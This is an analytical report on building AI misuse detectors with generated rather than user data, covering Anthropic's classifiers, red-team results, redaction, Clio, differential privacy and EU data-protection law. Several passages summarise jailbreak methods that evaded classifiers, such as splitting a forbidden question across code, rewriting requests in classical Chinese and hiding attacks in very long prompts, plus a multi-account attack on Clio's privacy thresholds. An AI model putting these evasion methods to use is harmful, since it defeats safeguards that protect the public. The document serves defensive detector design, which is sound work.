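A provider could avoid training a misuse detector on its users' conversations by generating examples instead. For a stalking detector, it would define what counts as a stalking request and have a language model write thousands of them. This is lawful for most text detectors, but it doesn't avoid the law on child sexual abuse images, because generated images can be illegal too.

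### From written rules to a detector

Anthropic's work on weapons is the most fully described example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the detector should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes purifying restricted chemicals and the allowed content includes high-school chemistry.
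2. A language model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slip through.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
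4. The developers add ordinary harmless text, then train one classifier to score prompts and another to score replies as the chatbot writes them.
5. They set the thresholds and test the system on attacks and conversations that it hasn't seen.

Sharma and colleagues found that the list of allowed content was essential for limiting wrongful refusals. For a stalking detector, the blocked list might include finding the new address of someone who has cut off contact, and the allowed list might include finding an address to serve court papers. The generator could then write pairs of requests that differ only in why the user wants the address, without needing to include any real former partner.

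Anthropic's harmless text came from outside contractors, not from its users. The company therefore trained the detector without production data.

### How Anthropic's detector performed

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

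The team then trained improved classifiers for chemical weapons, with a much longer list of allowed content and more varied examples. It tested them on 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data. The chatbot blocked more than 95% of attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

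Generated training data can therefore produce a usable detector, at least for this subject. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of how well the detector would stop determined attackers, because the team built the test attacks by combining jailbreak techniques and aimed them all at ten questions. The refusal rate also depends on the subject. When the team applied the improved method to the broader weapons rules, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

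Anthropic did test on real conversations, though. The 5,000 came from its users, and the team set the thresholds partly with WildChat.

Cunningham and colleagues again used generated data to train the successor, their two-stage system of 2026. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The extra computation was 3.5% of what the team's version of the earlier design required.

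The fall in flagged traffic from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the redesign's effect. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. They also trained the first-stage probe on about a quarter of the generated examples, because using more didn't improve it. A developer who already has a large generated dataset may gain little from generating more of the same kind.

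### Detectors that read the policy

An ordinary classifier infers the rules from labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a detector that can follow new rules without retraining. The provider gives it both a written policy and a conversation, and the model reasons about whether the conversation breaks the policy. If the detector keeps flagging people who want to serve court papers, the provider can add a sentence to the policy and try again the same day.

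Such a detector doesn't need a new training set for each policy, but a developer first has to train the underlying model to apply policies. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. The company doesn't say in the announcement where it got the content that the experts judged. A provider that downloads the finished model needs fewer examples of its own because OpenAI has already used examples to train it.

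The approach also has limits. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's test of several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. A model gets credit for a text only if it judges every policy correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. The model is also slow and expensive to run on everything, so for subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI still relies on small, conventionally trained classifiers to pick out relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review.

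*BARRED* (2026) combines the two approaches by describing a way to generate a training set from a policy and a few unlabelled examples, then train a detector on the generated data alone. The detector is specific to one policy but cheaper to run than a large model that reasons about every message. According to the paper, the two main difficulties are making the examples varied enough and keeping them faithful.

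None of these methods shows how a detector will behave on a provider's own traffic. A policy that seems clear to the person who wrote it may still flag thousands of innocent requests. The multilingual tests in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) evaluate the model as a chatbot, a use OpenAI doesn't intend, and don't directly measure how well it applies a policy in other languages. A provider with many Bengali-speaking users would have to test that itself, preferably on what those users write.

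### OpenAI's 2022 comparison

The best-known evidence for training on real data comes from OpenAI's 2022 moderation study. Markov and colleagues trained one detector on about 90,000 public examples. They added 69,000 synthetic examples for the second detector, and a further 60,000 labelled samples of live traffic for the third. They tested all three on live traffic. The scores below measure how well each detector found undesired content without raising false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

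| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With live traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Live traffic made a large difference in every row, most of all for self-harm. The team also found rare cases in that traffic, where targeted selection turned up about 22 times as many hateful threats as random sampling.

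The table is weaker evidence about generated data than it seems. The team says the 69,000 examples were meant to correct bias about identity groups, so those examples probably contained little about self-harm. The team generated its self-harm examples with GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. The third detector also had more training data than the others. Markov and colleagues found that adding large amounts of unchecked generated text made their detector worse, but a developer today could have a stronger model check the labels.

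The team also gave the first detector 100,000 unlabelled samples of live traffic and trained it to rely on features that public and live text share. Its self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281. Nobody had to read the samples to label them, but training on them still uses any personal data they contain.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that a small amount of real data can add a lot to a generated training set. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write conversations in which a chatbot's reply could have serious consequences. They trained probes on these conversations and tested them mostly on real text. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly.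 Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both generated and real data did better than one trained on the real data alone.

This is encouraging for a provider that wants to use few conversations, but "high-stakes" covers much more than misuse, including ordinary medical questions. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, which may have favoured detectors trained on examples it generated. However, people who checked its labels mostly agreed with them.

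The advantage of real data seems to grow with the amount available. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of text classification in several languages, found that generated and human-labelled examples were about equally useful up to 100 examples. After that, human-labelled data kept improving the classifiers, while generated data helped less and less. With 400 examples, the gap between them reached 5% for widely used languages and 10% for the others.

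How well generated examples work also depends on the subject. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which real data beat generated data on all ten tasks. The gap was small where labels were fairly objective and much larger where they were subjective. This might help to explain Anthropic's success, since whether a text explains how to purify a restricted chemical is a fairly factual question. Judging whether someone asking for an address is a stalker depends on tone, context and guesswork about motives.

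Hate speech is subjective as well, yet *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports respectable results with generated examples. The researchers had eight language models comment on 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers, and selected 67,452 examples for training. A small detector trained on them scored an average of 77.5% on four outside benchmarks and beat OpenAI's moderation tool on two of them. But one of the four benchmarks consisted of generated text, so the average doesn't measure performance on human writing alone.

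Testing a detector on generated text can be badly misleading. According to *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.941 out of 1 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.520 on text that people wrote. The human-written text came from a different dataset with its own labels, which may explain part of the gap. The model scored only 0.658 on GPT-4's text, so a good result on one generator's text doesn't guarantee a good result on another's.

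### Missing dialects and slang

Language models tend to write more correctly and more blandly than people do. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, tried to generate abusive messages in the style of players of the online game World of Tanks, but the results were generic and lacked the players' slang, so Pulipaka had a model rephrase real messages instead. When these paraphrases made up 5% of the training data, the detector's score rose from 0.597 to 0.623. At 10%, it fell to 0.585.

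The exact figures mean little. Every other proportion Pulipaka tried did worse than using no generated data, which suggests a lot of noise. The score also gave each category equal weight, although the test contained only eight threats and three extremist messages. The failure to imitate slang is more informative, because a developer would expect it from a model that has seen far more edited prose than game chat.

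Translation can add languages to a training set, but it may not reproduce how people mix languages, misspell words or refer to things indirectly. A provider could pay speakers of a dialect to write examples, which would supply the missing language without using anyone's private messages. The provider would still need some real conversations to find out which dialects its detector handles badly.

### Unfamiliar attacks

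A generator can produce many variations on attacks that its developers know about, but it may not produce new ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across a computer program and asked the chatbot to reassemble it. Four attack methods got past their version of the earlier Anthropic system on every test question. The remedy was to score the chatbot's reply in context, and the new detector still learned from generated examples. Anthropic had to see the attack first, but didn't need thousands of real copies to train the detector.

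The Chinese security company Sangfor divides the work in the same way when it updates its detector. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitors live traffic for attacks its detector misses. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, then language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples for retraining. On test sets drawn mostly from real traffic, the score for one category of political misinformation rose from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100. An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand.

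Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate examples are weak in such languages. Sangfor's staff then took over. Generated data may be least useful for attacks in languages where a provider also has the fewest real conversations.

Detectors can also miss a familiar kind of attack when it arrives in a new form. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, but only 1.3% after training on long prompts. The team had made the long attack prompts by adding openly licensed code to short requests, so this fix didn't depend on users' data. It made training about 22 times as expensive.

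### Unrealistic harmless examples

Anthropic's 44% refusal rate shows how badly a detector can perform when its developers concentrate on harmful content. The company reduced the problem mainly by describing more kinds of allowed content and adjusting the thresholds. Wrongful refusals still rose more noticeably among chemistry questions, where innocent requests look most like dangerous ones.

Generated examples can help a detector distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones on the same topic. For its gambling detector, Sangfor generated harmless examples that also mentioned gambling, such as messages discouraging it. The updated detector caught 99% of harmful messages, up from 43%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. If Sangfor had used unrelated harmless text, the detector might have learned to block any mention of gambling.

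But a developer has to imagine a harmless request that resembles misuse before a model can generate one. Google takes some of its harmless data from real traffic, after removing personal details, and adds expert-chosen cybersecurity questions and generated conversations. Even so, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, innocent cybersecurity requests, compared with 0.7% of general harmless prompts. The researchers did not test whether generated chat could have replaced the user traffic, so although Google's choice shows that real data are convenient, they may not be necessary.

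### When generated examples involve personal data

Examples that a model writes from rules alone may involve no personal data. If the model invents a former partner with a name, an illness and a new address, the text is not about a real person, even if many people share the name. The provider should still check the output, because language models can reproduce facts about real people from their own training data. Giving the model a list of invented names would reduce this risk.

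Writing the rules may also involve personal data. If staff read flagged conversations to work out what stalking requests look like, they are using personal data even if the finished rules don't mention anyone. A provider can justify having a few reviewers do this more easily than copying thousands of conversations into a training set.

A provider that generates examples from real conversations needs a justification before it starts. Putting the former-partner conversation into a prompt and asking for 20 variations is a further use of that conversation, subject to the same legal tests as training on it. This is true even if the provider deletes the original afterwards or uses differentially private generation, which limits how much any one conversation can influence the output.

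The variations can be personal data too. Pulipaka told the model to keep the exact meaning of each message, so a paraphrase of the request about the former partner would probably keep her name and illness. Sangfor's method for new jailbreaks is safer in this respect. Its generator extracts a technique, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, from the examples and then applies it to unrelated requests. For new kinds of harmful content, though, the generator imitates the examples directly.

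*PersonaHate* is a harder case. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read posts from the political board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and describe the likely author of each. They chose 1,285 of the resulting 305,616 descriptions, and didn't train on the real posts. Most authors would be hard to identify, and if nobody reasonably could identify them, the descriptions wouldn't be personal data. But a post can contain a name or other clues, and a description of an identifiable author's political beliefs would be special-category data. A description that matches its author more closely is more useful for generation but also poses a greater privacy risk.

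The GDPR's presumption for scientific research might cover such a study, but it usually wouldn't cover a company that does the same with its users' conversations to improve a product. The company would also find it much harder to argue that those users were unidentifiable, because it would know which account each conversation came from.

| How the provider makes its examples | Real conversations involved | What it has to justify |
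|---|---|---|
| From rules alone | None, if the rules and the people are invented | Little, beyond checking for real people in the output |
| From techniques extracted from attacks | A few dozen | Reading and analysing those attacks |
| By rewriting conversations | Every conversation it rewrites | The rewriting, and the training if people remain identifiable |
| By mixing generated and real data | Every real conversation in the mix | Training on those conversations |

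In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) warn that generated text may lack the complexity and noise of real text, and discuss selecting the generated examples that most resemble real ones. A provider that makes this comparison with its users' messages is processing those messages, even if none enters the training set, so the purpose limitation problem remains.

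### Whether real conversations are still necessary

A provider that relies on legitimate interest must show that less intrusive means wouldn't work "just as effectively". This becomes harder to show each time a detector trained on generated data performs well. Anthropic built a weapons detector without production data but reserves the right to train on flagged conversations, so a regulator could cite that research against the company.

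Anthropic could reply that weapons are an unusually clear subject, and that detectors of harassment or self-harm need to learn how people really talk. The evidence on subjective tasks gives this argument some support, but it doesn't show that training on real conversations is necessary. To show that, Anthropic would still have to compare detectors trained with and without them, separately for each kind of misuse.

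The gain from real data doesn't have to be large. If real data cut the false-alarm rate from 0.06% to 0.05%, about 1,000 fewer of every 10 million innocent conversations would be flagged. Generated data would then be less effective, and the provider could weigh the benefit of real data against the intrusion. It would still have to use no more conversations than the gain required. Results with 32 real examples in one study and 30 in another suggest that dozens of conversations may sometimes be enough, and the provider could perhaps get these from volunteers.

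Better generators also narrow some of the statutory exceptions. The AI Act's permissions to correct bias and to reuse data in a regulatory sandbox both require that synthetic data would not be sufficient. A provider that met this condition in 2022, when it had GPT-3, might not meet it now, so it should reassess whether synthetic data is sufficient whenever it retrains a detector or gets a better generator.

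The case for using real data is much stronger for testing than for training. If the developers overlooked a dialect when they wrote the training examples, they will probably overlook it again when they write the test. A provider can limit the intrusion by running a new detector in the background on live traffic, as Anthropic did, and keeping only the scores and the flagged conversations. If the detector flagged 0.05% of 300,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 150 to count the false alarms. Finding the misuse it missed would take far more reading, because reviewers would have to search the conversations it didn't flag.

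## Removing identities from real conversations

A provider that still needs real conversations can try to remove people's identities from them before using them for training or testing. It can mask names and other details, replace individual conversations with descriptions of large groups of them, or add random noise so that no single conversation has much influence on the result. Each method protects people less than its output suggests, or hides some of what a misuse detector needs to learn.

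### Masking details with Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text. It labels eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace each detail with a placeholder such as "[PRIVATE_PERSON]". The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a provider doesn't have to send conversations elsewhere to redact them. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

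The filter found 98% of the personal details in PII-Masking-300k, a public benchmark of synthetic text, and 94% of what it marked was personal, according to the model card from OpenAI (2026). If a conversation contains ten identifying details and the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each, it will miss at least one in about 18% of such conversations.

The filter did worse on SPY, a synthetic dataset of medical consultations and legal questions. It found 80% of the personal details, but only 41% of what it marked was labelled personal. The second figure is low partly because SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's details counted as an error. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the dataset, both figures rose to 96%. But a filter trained on SPY's labels also learns to leave other people's names in place, so it could expose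 the former partner. A provider that adapts the filter to its own traffic should label details about third parties too.

The filter is especially likely to miss addresses. In OpenAI's tests on short generated sentences, it caught 99% of names but only 41% of addresses when the words just before them made clear what was coming. Without that clue, it caught about 89% of names and 21% of addresses. It also caught only 67% of personal details with digits spelled out as words and 63% of those with odd spacing. Attack logs probably contain more of these spellings and spacings than ordinary text, since people trying to evade a detector often disguise what they type.

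OpenAI warns that the filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or safety guarantee". It recommends testing the filter on text like the organisation's own and keeping human review for sensitive material. A provider that follows this advice for medical conversations would have staff reading some of the text it is trying to protect.

### What remains after the name is gone

Suppose the request about the former partner looks like this after redaction: "Where does [PRIVATE_PERSON] live now? She stopped teaching harp at the music school in June and has dialysis on Tuesdays." The filter has worked as designed, because it has no category for jobs or health and OpenAI trained it to leave in context that isn't strongly linked to a person. But very few harp teachers have dialysis, so a colleague or another patient might recognise her.

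The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted in July 2026, give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the two details together single that person out. The draft lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who might recognise someone. These people rarely have access to a company's training data, but they could identify someone they know if it leaked.

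The provider could have a language model rewrite the second sentence as "She changed jobs and is having medical treatment." A stalking detector loses little from this, but a self-harm detector would lose more if the writer's own story were made vague in the same way.

Placeholders can also mislead a detector. If developers redact only the harmful examples, the detector may learn to treat "[PRIVATE_PERSON]" as a sign of misuse. Developers can avoid this by replacing real names with invented ones in both harmful and harmless examples. This also makes any real names the filter missed harder to spot.

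### Clio's summaries of groups

Instead of cleaning each conversation, a provider can discard the conversations and keep descriptions of what many of them have in common. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this to study what people use Claude for:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
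3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private information.
5. Another check by a model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts then browse the rest.

The minimum sizes matter because a summary of a group with only one conversation would describe that conversation alone. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group that is too small to keep.

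To test the system, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person or a small group. After the first step, the share fell to about 1.5%. None of the final descriptions scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 separate test examples.

These are good results for ordinary use, but the test doesn't show how Clio would withstand an attack. The same kind of model writes and checks the descriptions, so the check may miss a clue that the writer also missed. The minimum group sizes also don't ensure that the accounts in a group belong to different people. Someone could open 49 accounts and submit near-copies of what they think a target has written, helping to form a group in which the target is the only genuine member. The later steps might still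 remove the target's details, but they aren't guaranteed to.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. It also uses Clio to help find misuse. According to Tamkin and colleagues, these safety runs don't apply the minimum group sizes or the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts, so Clio no longer hides who the users are.

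Clio may be most useful for detector training as a way to find classifiers' mistakes. The team compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning a model judged the group to be. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because the personal details in a résumé make the request resemble an attempt to track someone. They also wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, but caught only 31% of a group of unconstrained role-play conversations on sensitive themes. A developer who knows that résumés cause false alarms can generate harmless ones for the next training set without keeping a real one.

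### The definition of differential privacy

Clio's safeguards are heuristic, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out. They have worked in tests, but they set no limit on what a new attack could reveal. Differential privacy does set such a limit. It applies to any computation M that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

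P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less the result reveals about whether a particular record was included. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the former-partner conversation is in a training set, and then studies the finished detector. Ignoring δ, if ε = 1, nothing they learn from the detector could justify raising that estimate above about 0.3%. If ε = 8, the estimate could rise to about 75%. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually reveal much less. But the mathematical guarantee at ε = 8 is weak, so the provider also has to rely on tests.

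The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. For a million conversations, δ should be far below one in a million.

*Urania* (2025) claims to be the first system to summarise chatbot conversations with this kind of guarantee. It groups the conversations with a differentially private method and describes each group using only keywords that several conversations share. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans*, the language model likewise only puts into words what the private computation has already released, so it can't leak more, whatever it writes. *CALLIOPE* (2026) does the same task without embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio uses to compare summaries.

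### Private training and private synthetic text

To train a detector with differential privacy, the developer calculates how much each example would change the model, caps that change, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The cap stops any one conversation from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

The developer can instead train a text generator with differential privacy and have it write examples for the detector. The privacy guarantee covers everything the generator writes, so staff can read and label the output freely. If they train the detector directly on real conversations, somebody still has to label those conversations first. Differential privacy limits what the trained detector reveals about the conversations, but it doesn't restrict who reads them before training.

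Results on standard classification tasks are encouraging. Yu, Naik and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 87.8% accuracy with differential privacy at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without it. Yue, Inan and colleagues, in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022), found that text from a generator trained with differential privacy was competitive in usefulness with text from one trained without it.

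Neither result transfers easily to misuse detection. The sentence task has about 390,000 training examples, split almost evenly among three categories, while a provider may have only a few dozen examples of a new kind of attack. An ε of 6.7 also allows a single training example to change the probability of a given training outcome by a factor of about 800.

### Protecting a record and protecting a person

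The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one conversation, a user with 20 conversations in the dataset has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. By the simplest calculation, 20 conversations at ε = 1 amount to ε = 20 for that user, so including their data could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 485 million. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans* raises a related problem, since a user with several conversations can affect both the grouping and several of the published statistics.

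The provider can fix this by treating everything from one account as a single record, or by using only one conversation per account. Either choice reduces accuracy and would also weaken a detector that looks for misuse spread over many conversations.

Even this doesn't fully protect the former partner, because she has no account. If the user asks about her from three accounts, the factor for her at ε = 1 is about 20 instead of 2.7. Her friends may mention her as well. To treat everything about her as one record, the provider would again have to search all its conversations for her.

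Retraining also weakens the guarantee. If a provider retrains its detector every month on the same conversations at ε = 1 each time, the year's twelve versions could together reach ε = 12. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with each version. A provider that quotes a single ε should therefore say whether it applies to a conversation or an account, and how many versions of the detector it covers.

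### Why rare misuse is hard to protect and detect

All these methods protect people by hiding what is unusual, and that can include serious misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding something like a single case of extreme misuse. Differential privacy, by definition, limits how much one conversation can change the result, so a detector can't learn much from an attack that appears in only one conversation.

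The size of the problem depends on ε. A common way to publish a list of patterns is to count the accounts behind each one, add random noise to the count, and publish the pattern only if the noisy count passes a threshold. The table shows what happens to a new attack that appears in three accounts, assuming each account counts towards only one pattern and δ is one in a million.

| ε | Largest factor | Highest justified estimate, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the new attack appears in the list |
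|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | Less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% | 97% |

At ε = 1, the attack stays hidden until it has spread to about 14 accounts. At ε = 8, the provider will almost certainly see it, but the privacy guarantee for the people in those conversations is weak.

Private training has a similar effect. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that it reduces accuracy much more for groups with few training examples than for common ones. In a misuse detector, the rare groups could be the most dangerous requests, or harmless messages in a dialect that few users write.

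Differential privacy is much better suited to measuring how often a detector flags ordinary traffic. If a detector flags 150 of 300,000 conversations, the noise at ε = 1 will usually change the published count by only one or two. A provider could therefore use strong privacy settings for statistics about innocent users and rely on reviewers and generated examples for rare attacks.

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data after *EDPS v SRB*

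Data-protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a provider has a strong reason to call its redacted conversations anonymous. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified when an organisation can call data anonymous. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It hadn't told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB had therefore broken its duty to inform them.

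Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the court's three main conclusions. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the organisation that receives them, because that organisation may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data applies when the data are collected, so whether Deloitte could later identify anyone didn't affect the SRB's duty.

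The same redacted conversation can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The table shows how the judgment and the EDPB's draft would apply to the former-partner conversation, assuming the provider keeps the original. The answers are estimates because the consultation on the draft only closed on 30 October 2026.

| Who holds the redacted copy | Likely status |
|---|---|
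| The provider | Personal data, because it can match the copy to the original |
| A labelling company working for the provider | Personal data, because the provider's ability to identify people counts |
| An independent university | Possibly anonymous, if the university can't realistically identify anyone |
| Anyone, after publication | Anonymous only if nobody likely to obtain it could realistically identify her |

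The university's copy would not be anonymous if it still mentioned the harp and the dialysis. A contract forbidding the university to identify anyone would not be enough either. The EDPB says a contractual ban doesn't count as a legal one and can only add to technical protection. The provider also has to consider whether people the university could hire, or attackers who might steal the data, could identify anyone.

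Under the draft, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though it needn't be zero. The EDPB proposes three tests: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer something about them from it. Data that pass all three can safely be treated as anonymous, while failing any one means closer analysis is needed. Long conversations would often fail the first test, because hardly any two are alike. Clio's published descriptions are much more likely to pass.

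A dataset is anonymous only if no one in it can be identified. If 100 of 100,000 redacted conversations still identify someone and the provider can't separate them, it has to treat the whole set as personal data. A filter that leaves identifying details in 18% of conversations falls far short of this standard. Redaction can still help the provider pass the compatibility and balancing tests, where reducing the risk counts even if some remains.

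The European Commission's proposal to redefine personal data was meant to follow this judgment. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EDPS expressed clear unease about the new definition in February 2026. The judgment doesn't bind UK courts, but the ICO's guidance also accepts that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

### When a detector contains personal data

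A detector may still contain traces of its training conversations after the provider deletes them. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model's parameters can retain personal data in mathematical form, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the chance of extracting their data from the model or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. Regulators decide this case by case and expect documented evidence.

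A detector that outputs only a score can't reproduce a conversation, but an attacker who already has the text may be able to tell whether the detector was trained on it, because models often score their training examples with unusual confidence. An attacker could test a stalking detector by submitting "Where does she live now?" with 1,000 different names, and one odd score might suggest that somebody had asked about that woman. This attack could easily fail against a detector trained on thousands of varied examples, but the provider should try it before claiming that the model is anonymous.

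The design of the detector also affects the risk. A language model that explains its decisions can repeat a name in an explanation. A detector that compares each message with a library of known attacks contains those attacks, so it is anonymous only if the library is. The EDPB also wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model. A provider that publishes its detector for download therefore needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that keeps it on its own servers and shows users only a refusal.

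Training on redacted conversations with differential privacy and testing the resulting model against known attacks would provide good evidence. The EDPB's list of relevant measures includes making the training data less identifiable, preventing extraction, and showing resistance to up-to-date attacks.

### What follows if the training was unlawful

Suppose a provider trained its stalking detector on the former partner's medical details without an Article 9 exception. Opinion 28/2024 mainly discusses training without a lawful basis under Article 6, but its account of regulators' powers is a good guide here. Regulators can fine the provider, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the provider to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

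Whether the provider may keep using the detector depends partly on whether the detector is anonymous. If it still contains personal data, the regulator has to examine the later use separately. If the provider relies on legitimate interest to run the detector, the unlawful training counts against the provider. If another company deploys the detector, the EDPB expects that company to have appropriately checked whether the training was lawful, for example by looking at the source of the data and any ruling against the developer.

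If the provider can show that the detector is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, and the EDPB says the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. The new conversations the detector scans are still personal data, so the provider needs a lawful basis for scanning them. The regulator can still punish a company for the original training, even if the company later makes the model anonymous. Some national laws are stricter. Italy's data-protection code, which the EDPB cites, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

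An order to erase a detector is easier to justify than one to erase a large general-purpose model, because retraining a detector usually costs far less. But immediate erasure could leave a chatbot unprotected against misuse by stalkers. Since the EDPB lets regulators consider retraining as a remedy, a regulator might sensibly give the provider a few weeks to train a replacement without the unlawful data, then require it to delete the old detector. A provider that has recorded which conversations went into each version could comply much more easily than one that has to start again.

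## Secure environments for restricted data

Redaction and added noise protect people by changing the data, which can remove the details a detector needs to learn from. A provider can instead leave the conversations intact and restrict which people and programs can use them. This suits a self-harm detector, for example, because the signs of distress it has to recognise stay in the text. The provider could train the detector in a secure enclave, let approved researchers work on a controlled server, or send the model to where the data are stored.

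### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the rest of the computer can't read. Companies usually encrypt data in storage and in transit but decrypt it in memory to use it, and an administrator of the machine could copy it then. In an enclave, the chip encrypts the memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only encrypted data.

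An enclave offers little protection if it runs a program that sends the data elsewhere. Remote attestation lets an outsider check the program before the enclave receives the data. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware to the training program, and the chip signs the results with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones, which reveals a change to even one line of the program.

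A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. To learn that, the outsider also needs the source code and must be able to build a program from it with exactly the same hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody outside the chip manufacturer can do this for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because manufacturers keep that code secret.

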